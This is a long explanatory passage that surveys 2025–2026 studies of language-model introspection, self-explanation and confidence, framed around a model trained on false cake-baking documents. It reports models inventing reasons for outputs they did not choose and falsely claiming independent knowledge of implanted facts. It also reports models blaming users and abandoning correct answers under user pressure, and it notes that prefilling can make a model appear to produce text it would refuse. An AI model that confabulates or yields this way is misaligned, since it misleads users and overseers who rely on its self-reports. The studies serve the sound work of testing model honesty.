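Two 2026 studies looked inside open models for the mechanism that links the disturbance to the report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They broke the model's activations down into smaller features and measured the effects of changing those features. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not an independent check of the original finding.

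By default, a group of "gate" features pushes the model to answer that it detects nothing. The model also has a very large number of "evidence carriers", each of which responds to a different kind of disturbance. An injected concept activates some of these, and they suppress the gates, which allows the model to report an injection. Resetting the leading gates to their undisturbed values reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended on largely separate processes in later layers, so a model can report an injection without being able to name the concept.

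The researchers also tested whether detection was just another form of the bias towards "yes". If a single direction in the activations controlled the answer, a pattern and its exact opposite could not both lead the model to report an injection. But for pairs of concepts that the model often detected, both the pattern and its opposite did so 23.3% of the time, so a single direction explained only part of the result.

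The ability appears to come from later training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, a difference between the two rates first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. An earlier stage of fine-tuning on example answers had not produced it.

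Later training can also make models less willing to report what they detect. When the researchers removed a pattern associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. A small learned adjustment to the model raised detection on new concepts by about 75 percentage points without adding false reports. So a model's statement that it notices nothing unusual is poor evidence that nothing unusual is there.

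In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in three smaller models. They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own reply as evidence. On average, the models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, also wrongly named a position in 37% of trials without an injection.

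The researchers traced these answers to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. One group of heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the location. When the researchers restored the first group to its undisturbed state, the models tended to answer "none", even when the later heads still carried the location.

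The two studies differ on which components matter. Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head had much effect in Gemma 3 27B, and traced detection mainly to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The studies used different models and tasks, so there may be more than one mechanism.

### Whether detection amounts to introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may pass these tests by noticing that something is odd, whether or not the oddity is internal. They repeated Lindsey's experiment on open models and added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but included instructions telling the model, for example, that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

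Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B at first gave results like Claude's, with few false reports and some successful detections. But they also classified some trials with altered prompts as injected thoughts. The researchers then gave the models three choices: an injected thought, a manipulated prompt, or neither. Llama performed near chance, and Gemma mostly chose "neither". The models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their instructions.

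Singh and colleagues also argue more broadly that introspection, in the strong sense, requires a second process that takes the model's first process as its object. Using activations is not enough, because a model does that for every task, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. Correct answers alone cannot show that a second process exists, and in their view the circuit that Macar and colleagues found is equally consistent with ordinary anomaly detection.

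Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspective. In their experiment, the text was identical with and without the injection, so the anomaly existed only in the activations. Under Lindsey's criteria, which they adopt, a model's report of the anomaly can count as introspective access even if the model doesn't know what is unusual or why.

Part of this disagreement is about what should count as "introspection". The three-way test may also be too strict. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts probably produce activations so similar to injected ones that no model could always tell them apart. They do not rule out that models can introspect. They also could not test Claude, because only Anthropic can change its activations. Their results still matter for the cake model, because noticing an oddity would not help it explain where 450 came from if it could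 not tell whether the oddity came from the conversation or from its own processing.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment that does involve conflicting beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave models a false claim in the context, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly "Paris" and "Rome" were each represented in the activations. They showed the models 30 labelled examples and asked them to predict which of three levels matched the strength of each belief. They interpreted success as a sign that the models could monitor their own beliefs.

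The models' predictions were right between 42% and 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the model's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", which gave no sign of a conflict in the context. It was right between 50% and 57% of the time. The researchers suggest that the classifier relied on how common the names are, because models tend to have learned more about common names, and their answers about them are harder to change. The models could have made their predictions the same way, without detecting the conflict.

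## How the explanation is put together

A model answers a question about its own reasons the way it answers any other question, by predicting what text should come next. When the user asks the cake model why its two temperatures differ, the model starts a new computation. It has to build the explanation from the text of the conversation, the activations it has kept from processing that text, and the general knowledge in its weights.

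### What the model can draw on

The text contains the recipe, the later reply and the user's question. The model can tell from these that it contradicted itself, but not why, because the cause came before the conversation. The text may also be less complete than the user thinks, since some services delete a model's chain of thought once it has answered.

The kept activations are in the key-value cache, where a model stores part of its activations for each position in the text as it reads and writes. It can use them when it processes later positions. So when the cake model reaches the word "why", it can still use some of what it computed just before it wrote "450".

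*Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether a model can report on this store. The researchers injected one of nine concepts, such as cats, bread or fear, into the cache and then asked the model whether anyone had injected one. Without extra information in the prompt, the injection made almost no difference to the answer. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its cached data, the model identified the injection in 39.9% of cases, with false reports in 0.8%.

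The cake model could not find the cause in its cache even with perfect access to it. The model computed the stored activations from its weights and the conversation, and neither contains a record of the false documents.

The weights do contain plenty of material for an explanation, including the facts that people mistype numbers, that ovens differ, and that language models learn from texts that disagree. The model has also learned from the artificial documents that professional bakers recommend 450°F, so it may well give that as its reason. This answer would be close to the cause, since the documents' claim about bakers led the model to write 450. But the answer would present that claim as a fact about baking, leaving the user more convinced of the false temperature.

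The true cause could be in the weights only if the training texts had described the experiment, but Slocum and colleagues published their study after Meta had trained the model. A later model could learn about the study but would have no way to tell whether it was one of the models studied. The best answer the cake model could give is something like "I seem to have learned both figures, and I don't know how."

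### Why a reason comes more easily than "I don't know"

Pretraining gives a model little practice at answering "I don't know why I said that." In ordinary writing, "Why did you say that?" is usually followed by a reason, such as that the speaker misread a label or was thinking of a different recipe. A model therefore predicts its training texts more accurately if it assigns a higher probability to such reasons than to an admission of ignorance. Lindsey makes the related point that training data full of people describing their own thoughts gives models "a playbook for *acting* like introspective agents", whether or not they are introspective.

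Later training may strengthen the habit. Developers often show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model, a second program that scores answers, to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that score well. In the standard formula, which Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, also uses, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

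P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose people compare three explanations from the cake model. One is true, one is false but equally plausible, and one is "I don't know". The people can't see the model's activations or training data, so they can judge only how the explanations read. If the two plausible explanations each score 2 and "I don't know" scores 1, the true explanation beats the false one 50% of the time, so that comparison doesn't train the model to prefer either. Both beat "I don't know" about 73% of the time, which trains the model to give a reason.

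The scores in this example are made up, and developers can tell raters to reward admissions of ignorance. Still, a rater who can't check an explanation can't reward it for being true. Szeider (2026) suggests in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* that training on human ratings may encourage plausible explanations, which sound reasonable, over faithful ones, which reflect what happened in the model. Szeider offers this as a possible cause and did not compare models with and without such training.

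A model's account of simple addition shows that the two kinds of explanation can differ even without tampering. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. To add 36 and 59, the model used parallel paths. One estimated the sum, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method schools teach.

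Anthropic, which carried out the study, suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing it. Its explanation correctly described how many people add, but not what the model had just done, and the user could not tell this from the words. The finding concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, doing a sum in a single step. A model that writes out the carrying in its chain of thought may really use that carrying to get the answer.

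### Which internal states a model can put into words

A model may be able to report some of its internal activity more easily than the rest. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a set of activity patterns that a model can express in language. They call this set the J-space and locate it in a band of the model's middle layers.

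Claude can use patterns in the J-space for many purposes. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), once "France" is active there, Claude can give the country's capital, currency or continent. But Claude does most things without the J-space, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar. When the researchers stopped Claude from using it, the model still held a normal conversation but lost its more complex abilities.

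If Claude's division also holds in the cake model, the model may recall a simple fact like the oven temperature of 450 largely outside the part of the network that it can describe. It could then report the figure and reason about it without being able to report how it chose 450 over 350. No one has tested this with an implanted fact, and the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) give an outside assessment in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but it is a commentary, not a replication. They based it on exchanges with one of Anthropic's researchers while Anthropic's report was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

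### A word put in the model's mouth

Lindsey tested whether a model uses its earlier activations when it explains its earlier output. The experiment used prefilling, in which a user or developer writes part of the model's reply. Anyone can use prefilling to make a model appear to have produced text it would normally refuse to produce, so developers train models to recover when this happens.

A trial went as follows:

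1. The researcher showed the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked for the word that came to mind.
2. Instead of letting the model answer, the researcher filled in an unrelated word, for example "bread".
3. The researcher asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

The models typically answered that "bread" was an accident, which was correct in the sense that they had not chosen the word. A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence, working out what it would have produced, and finding that "bread" was unlikely. It could also look back at the prediction it had already made before "bread" appeared and find that the word did not match.

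To tell these apart, Lindsey ran some trials in which he added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the original sentence, before the prefilled word. The text stayed the same. In these trials, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for having thought of it. In one published example, it confidently gave a plausible reason. In another, it began to justify the word, then described its justification as bizarre and withdrew it.

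Lindsey repeated the trial with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, using another Claude model to judge whether each reply disowned the word. Several controls narrow down what caused the change:

- **A different concept.** Lindsey injected the pattern for some other word before "bread" appeared. This did not have the same effect, so a disturbance alone is not enough. The injected concept has to match the prefilled word.
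- **A later injection.** Lindsey injected the matching pattern while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word. The model went on disowning the word as often as before, so the concept has to be present before the word appears.
- **Copying the sentence.** Lindsey asked the model to repeat the original sentence under the same injection, to check that the injection had not simply overwritten what the model read.

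The model's answer therefore depended on what its activations contained before the word appeared. This is some real access to an earlier state, which a reader with only the transcript could not have. Lindsey suggests that part of the network compares each word of a reply with what the model had been about to say. Such a check would be useful in ordinary operation because it would help a model recognise a prefill.

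The same check gave a false answer when Lindsey inserted the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations. The model had not chosen the word "bread", but the check took the concept's presence as a sign of intention, since nothing in the activations showed that a researcher had put it there. The model then made up a reason for choosing the word.

The cake model is in a similar position, except that fine-tuning, rather than an injection, made 450 prominent. If the user asked whether it had meant to write 450, a check of this kind would find that the figure matched its earlier prediction, and the model could correctly say yes. Any reason it added would have to come from something other than this check.

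The experiment leaves some doubt about how directly the model accesses its earlier intention. Even if the model recalculates what it would have said, it must use its activations for the sentence, which the injection had altered. Lindsey accepts that there is a range of possibilities between recalculating an answer and reading a stored intention. The effect was strongest when Lindsey injected the concept slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting it at the layer about two thirds of the way through, which worked best for detecting injected thoughts, had no effect here, so a model may use different mechanisms for the two tasks. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and many other Claude models showed it to a smaller degree.

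### Choice blindness in people

People also explain choices they did not make. In a 1977 study, as Wu recounts it, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and they instead described differences between the pairs that did not exist.

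Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces, asked which they preferred, then secretly handed them the other one and asked for their reasons. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of cases. Otherwise they gave confident and detailed reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. Later experiments also found it for moral and political opinions, although people noticed the change more often, in a third to a half of cases. In some cases the effect lasted, and people later chose the face they had been told they preferred.

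In a single-author preprint, Wu repeated the experiment with a task that developers use to train language models. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice.

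The 50 people failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them never objected. One person had picked an answer explaining that Lucifer's title "morning star" came from the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Some of these people may have noticed swaps without saying so. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person wrote in their justification that this was not the response they had chosen. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation. Some justifications also matched the response the person had originally chosen, as though they remembered its content without realising that the page had changed. Wu's figure therefore measures how often people objected, and the share who were unaware is probably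 lower than it suggests.

### The same test on fifteen models

Wu then ran a version of the test on 15 language models, using 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose a response and gave its reasons. The researcher replied calmly that the model had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate.

Most models did much better than the people. Nine of the 15 accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the researcher 99 times out of 100. The one time it failed, its first answer had called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive", but it then argued that A was the stronger response because it was focused and clear.

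The comparison with people is uneven. People had to remember which response they had chosen, because the page no longer showed both, while the models only needed to reread their first answer in the context. To find out how much the models depended on that text, Wu removed the reasons from the first answer and left only the choice, "A" or "B".

DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false statement in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it, while one became less likely. Six models still caught nearly every false statement. Wu concludes that some models detect a misattribution by matching it against the words of their earlier reasoning, and that others judge the original responses again. Both methods use visible text and require no memory of having made the choice.

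The summary of Wu's paper makes the stronger claim that detection relies on "shallow text matching", but only four of the 15 models got significantly worse. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is also odd if detection works that way, because the letter it had chosen was still in the context and directly contradicted the researcher. The model may have accepted the researcher's statement over its own earlier answer because the context no longer contained an argument for that answer.

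Wu also found that models were more likely to give way when their first preference was weak. But Wu measured strength indirectly, by whether the preference agreed with the choice of earlier human raters, not by how firmly the model held it.

Models often abandoned an earlier choice under pressure, even when they could find it in the record. In another condition, the researcher stated the model's choice correctly but added that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models with valid results, the median rate of giving in was about 91%. A model's explanation to a dissatisfied user may therefore reflect what the user seems to want, even when the correct record is available to the model.

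### One argument for two answers

In the cake conversation, the user challenges the model by pointing to its earlier words. More often, the challenge comes from a document. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, another single-author preprint, Jeripity Venkata (2026) studied the reasons eight models gave when a document contradicted what they had learned.

The 200 questions covered facts about famous and obscure subjects, such as who directed a certain film. For the obscure ones, Jeripity Venkata compared two settings. In one, the model had apparently answered the question before the user said that a source gave a different answer. In the other, the model was instructed to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In both, the model wrote out its reasoning before its final answer.

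In 71 cases, the same model followed the document in one setting and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" from the two pieces of reasoning, then measured how similar they were, using a score that is near 1 for texts with almost the same meaning. The average score was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when a model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions. The reasoning for opposite answers was about 96% as similar as the reasoning for matching ones.

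One question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer whom the document called a politician. In both settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Seki had discovered a famous comet in 1965 and taught the guitar. In one setting it rejected the document as inconsistent with these facts. In the other it accepted the document and suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician. The facts could support either answer, so they don't explain why it gave a different one in each setting.

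The method makes the reasoning look more alike than it was. A model that follows a document because the user vouched for it would explain this with phrases like "the source you found says", and Jeripity Venkata removed those phrases. The remaining text was mostly information about the subject, which need not change when the answer does. The result is a good warning against treating a list of facts as an account of a decision, but it doesn't prove that the models concealed or misunderstood what influenced their answers.

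GPT-4o's reasoning, however, did change reliably with its answer, though this result rests on only 12 pairs. It cited particular facts when it kept to its own answer, and said that it did not know in the other setting. For models that produce hidden reasoning before their visible reply, the hidden reasoning changed more between opposite answers than the visible reasoning did, with average similarities of 0.709 and 0.787. Nearly all of that difference came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The visible explanation may therefore leave out some of what changed in the hidden reasoning. The models' confidence ratings were slightly more informative than their arguments.

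Some explanations were invented. Jeripity Venkata searched 2,763 answers that had followed the document for claims that the model had known the false fact independently. Llama 4 Maverick appeared to make such a claim in 15.2% of its answers, and the other models in between 3.6% and 6.2%. About 40% of these apparent claims were false alarms, which would bring Llama's rate down to about 9%. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, but no such village exists. Sutradhar and Roger had to train a model to pass off a claim from its context as its own knowledge, but Llama sometimes did so without such training.

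A model can also reconcile two conflicting claims by supposing that someone else made a mistake. Some of Cetoli's models blamed a typing error for a word that a program had inserted. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, found that models with a false belief about what a user had asked for often blamed the user when shown the truth.

### A tool that changes nothing

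The wording around a question can also change what a model says about itself. Szeider tested self-reports for what the paper calls semantic invariance. If a report describes a real state, it should stay the same when only the surrounding language changes.

Four leading models from late 2025 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. The models were not told that the task was impossible. With each action, they had to describe their current processing state and rate it from 1, "at ease", to 7, "maximum distress". Szeider treats these ratings purely as output and does not claim that the models felt anything.

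In half of the runs, the models could also use a tool called "reset_state". According to its description, it cleared internal caches and would help if the model noticed "elevated processing strain", but it only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the other runs, the models had a tool that returned an equally uninformative message about the system's status. Szeider compared the rating a model gave when it used a tool with its rating at the next action.

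| Model | Average rating when using the reset tool | Change after the reset tool | Change after the status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.08 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.00 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.66 | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 4.52 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

All four models reported less distress after the fake reset, although none of them completed the task. For GPT-5.1, the difference between the two tools was too small to rule out chance, perhaps because its ratings were low to begin with. The models chose when to use the reset, so they may have used it when their ratings were at a peak and about to fall anyway. The status tool is a partial check on this, since the models also chose when to use it.

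Szeider next varied the tool's description and its message separately. The description alone produced the full effect in all four models. The message alone had no effect on GPT-5.1 and a smaller effect on Opus 4.5 and Grok 4. The separation was imperfect because the supposedly neutral message still included a statement that the model's processing state had been reset.

Szeider also instructed the models to report only on whether their submissions were succeeding, and to treat any language about strain as cosmetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still reported relief after using the tool. Opus 4.5 stopped using it, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

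The models may have written whatever fitted a story about a reset, while nothing relevant changed inside them. Or the tool's description may have altered their internal processing, and they may have reported that change accurately when they gave lower ratings. Szeider compares the second possibility to a placebo. A patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may really be in less pain. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right. Either way, describing a tool that did nothing affected what the models said about themselves, so a lower rating was not evidence that the task was going better.

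The models in Szeider's experiment had to rate a current state with every action. Szeider did not test unprompted remarks or explanations of earlier answers. But the cake model's user could easily introduce the same kind of influence by asking, "Were you thinking of a convection oven?" The question puts a ready-made reason into the context, and nothing in the model's activations or weights would show that the reason is false.

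## How confident the model can be in its explanation

Suppose the cake model tells the user that later training taught it the wrong temperature, and that it is 95% sure. The 95% is its stated confidence. Its justified confidence is how probable the explanation is given the evidence the model has. These can differ widely, because a model may state 95% confidence in a guess, or sound hesitant about a contradiction that anyone can see in the conversation.

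A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 95 of every 100 explanations it gives with 95% confidence are true. To check this, a researcher needs many explanations known to be true or false. Trivia questions have an answer key, but a researcher can know where a model's beliefs came from only after implanting them or tracing them through the training data. Most calibration studies therefore measure confidence in answers, and their results apply to explanations only indirectly.

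### Three claims in one explanation

"False documents taught me 450, and that is why my answers conflict" makes three separate claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | In the cake case | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Two beliefs conflict. | The model holds that most cakes bake at 450°F and also that they bake at 350°F. | Both figures in the conversation, and further questions that keep bringing out each of them |
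| A particular one is false. | 450°F is wrong. | A reliable source outside the model, or a test in a real oven |
| The conflict has a particular cause. | Artificial documents added 450°F to a model that had already learned 350°F. | Training records, or a comparison with the model as it was before that training |

The model can be almost certain it gave conflicting answers, because both figures are in its context. It has less reason to think it holds conflicting beliefs, since one figure could be a fluke.

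Models can misjudge their own consistency. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, gave early OpenAI models number sequences with more than one valid continuation. The sequence 7, 11, 15 can continue with 19, if each number is 4 more than the last, or with 15 under a less obvious rule. They asked a model for the next number in one conversation and the rule in another, then showed it both answers and asked whether they were consistent. GPT-4 underestimated how often its answers were consistent, while the weaker models tended to overestimate it.

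The model can't tell from the conversation which temperature is false. Its weights support both figures, and in the tests by Slocum and colleagues, warnings and longer reasoning did little to expose an implanted belief. A model that can search the web could look up cake recipes and then be justifiably confident that 450°F is wrong, because the evidence would come from outside its weights.

Recipes would not explain why the conflict arose. The model might have learned 450°F from a carelessly written website, from a page about pizza that it overgeneralised, or from documents that researchers wrote to mislead it. All of these explanations fit the same conversation and recipes, so someone would need to know what the model was trained on to choose between them.

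A model should usually be most confident that its beliefs conflict, less confident about which belief is false, and least confident about what caused the false belief. This is partly a matter of logic. False documents can explain the conflict only if there is a conflict and 450°F is false, so that explanation can't be more probable than both claims being true. If the model is 98% sure of the conflict and, given the conflict, 90% sure that 450°F is the false figure, it can be at most 88% sure of any explanation that requires both.

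This order of confidence can change with the evidence. A developer with complete training records might know where both figures came from before anyone had checked which was right. A model can also be very confident in a vague cause, such as "my training gave me both figures", because it could hardly have learned them any other way, but such an explanation gives the user almost no information.

### The cake case in Bayes' rule

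Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. In this example, where all the numbers are illustrative, the claim is that later training implanted the 450°F figure. Before hearing any explanation, the user gives this claim a probability of 5%, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

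The model then says, "Later training taught me the wrong temperature." Suppose it would tell this story with probability 0.8 if the claim were true. It has read a great deal about how language models are trained, so it would also tell the story with probability 0.8 if the claim were false:

1/19 × 0.8/0.8 = 1/19

The probability is still 5%. The user also learns nothing when the model says it is 95% sure, if it says this equally often about true and false stories.

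Now suppose the user sees a training record showing that developers loaded a large batch of baking documents after pretraining, and that such a record is 20 times likelier if the claim is true:

1/19 × 20 = 20/19

Odds of 20 to 19 are a probability of about 51%. The evidence is fairly strong, but the claim started out improbable, so it is now only about as likely to be true as false. Reaching 90% would take a likelihood ratio of 171. A copy of the first record would add nothing, but an independent record of the same strength would raise the probability to about 95%.

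A model's explanation could in principle be as informative as the record. If the model gave a certain explanation in 10% of the cases where it was true and 0.5% of the cases where it was false, the likelihood ratio would again be 20. But researchers have not measured these rates for explanations of where a belief came from, and the model's training gives little reason to expect the two rates to differ much.

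### Fluency and repeated answers

A fluent explanation is easier to believe, but the model can write one even when it doesn't know the cause. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) found that models' reported confidence was negatively related to their accuracy, and attributed that confidence to surface fluency. Asking the models to explain themselves did not reliably help, and it shifted them from choosing an answer towards writing coherent justifications.

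The user might instead ask the cake model the same question in five fresh conversations and get the same story each time. If the answers came from five independent witnesses, and each doubled the odds that the story was true, the combined likelihood ratio would be 2⁵, or 32, which would raise the probability from 5% to about 63%. But all five answers come from the same weights. If those weights make a false story likely in one conversation, they make it likely in the next, so after the first answer, the other four are expected whether or not the story is true and add no evidence. If each answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, even independent repeats would leave the probability at 5%.

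Bartsch and colleagues tested models on number sequences that each had several valid rules. A model's stated rule matched its next number in 67% to 82% of cases, even though it gave the two in separate conversations. If the models had picked at random among valid answers, the researchers would have expected 9% to 15%. Shared weights can produce this much agreement because they give the model the same tendency to favor one valid rule in both conversations.

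*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared two measures of confidence in two models' answers to 100 trivia questions. One was the model's stated confidence, and the other was how well its answer agreed with three additional answers. Each measure's score is how often it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models, while agreement scored 0.765 and 0.790. The models made only 17 errors between them, and in six of these all three additional answers supported the mistake.

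Stated confidence did well in this very small sample, which is a reason not to dismiss it altogether. But it also depended on how the prompt was worded. When the researchers used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same fixed answers, the ratings changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and the ratings for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

When a model leans strongly towards one answer to a trivia question, that is a fair sign the answer is correct, because most of what the model has read about well-known facts is true. But the cake model leans towards 450°F because it was trained on false documents, and it may lean towards a particular story about its training only because people often write such stories.

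Disagreement between the model's explanations is more informative than agreement. If the model attributes the same contradiction to a typing error in one conversation, a convection oven in the next and a pastry textbook in the third, at most one of these can be the whole explanation. The user then has good reason to distrust the next answer too.

### Confidence and self-criticism in six frontier models

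Early work on calibration was fairly encouraging. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Tian and colleagues asked models trained on human feedback to give a numerical confidence rating with each answer. The ratings could be surprisingly well calibrated, depending on the model and the phrasing of the request.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), a recent case study, found much worse results on a task that invites stereotyping. Lee showed six models three handwritten answers to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written formally and cautiously, and the 45-year-old had written about hockey tickets. The models had to match each answer to a writer and state their confidence in each match. Random matching would be right a third of the time.

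The table gives accuracy and confidence when the models saw the answers without any background. The correlation also includes three other versions of the task. It would be 1 if confidence perfectly tracked correctness. The last column covers explanations the models gave after Lee revealed the true ages.

| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence | Correlation between confidence and correctness | Explanations that mentioned stereotypes |
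|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | about 0 | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | about 0 | 68 of 114 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but its confidence in a particular answer did not indicate whether that answer was right. Users therefore could not rely on it to decide which answers to trust. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o made more mistakes when they were more confident.

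DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model. After learning the true ages, it often said it had relied on stereotypes, such as assuming that a sports fan who made a grammatical slip was a teenager. It was also the least accurate and most confident model. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis does not correspond to the quality of its judgement.

The diagnosis may well have been correct, but the model could have reached it without access to how it had made the choice. Once it had the ages, it could compare them with its answers, as any reader could. The comparison between models also depends mostly on DeepSeek V4 and on a count of words containing "stereotyp", and a model that matched the writers correctly had less reason to mention stereotypes.

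The self-criticism could not improve later answers, because each session started afresh and Lee never asked a model to try again after the reveal. The results show that frank self-criticism is a poor sign of reliable judgement, but not whether it could help within a conversation.

The study has one author, three texts and no human comparison. Lee chose texts that run against stereotypes, so a model whose confidence was reasonable for ordinary writing could still look overconfident here. Lee has also lost the signed originals, so no one can recheck them.

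### Confidence in an answer because it is the model's own

A model's confidence can also change when it sees its earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then let it answer again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In some trials they added advice attributed to a fictional second model, along with its supposed accuracy.

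Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Without any advice, it never changed a visible answer. The researchers also measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, adjusted to match its accuracy on a large set of questions. With no advice and the first answer hidden, its confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. With the answer visible, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high on average, although it received no new evidence.

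The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of those trials, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. Simple copying does not explain the bias either, because Gemma rejected a visible wrong answer 74.5% of the time on an easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even.

Gemma also reacted too strongly to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% confident in one latitude, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other. By Bayes' rule, its odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7, which is a confidence of 63%. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as the rule required after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, all now old models,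 similarly tended to keep their first answers when they could see them.

The experiment tested factual choices, not explanations. If the same biases affect explanations, the cake model would become more confident in its story just because it had written it. It would then lose too much confidence if the user objected. It would have learned nothing new about its training in either case.

### The case for privileged access

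A model's account of itself would deserve more weight if the model had privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider with the same records would lack. The best-known evidence comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could.

A typical question described a prompt, such as continuing the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and asked for the second letter of the answer the model would give. If the model would answer "Togo", the correct reply is "o". The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. They then tested both models on new kinds of prompt.

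Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting itself (49.4%) than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o (36.6%). Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap. Llama's predictions about itself were also much better calibrated than GPT-4o's predictions about Llama.

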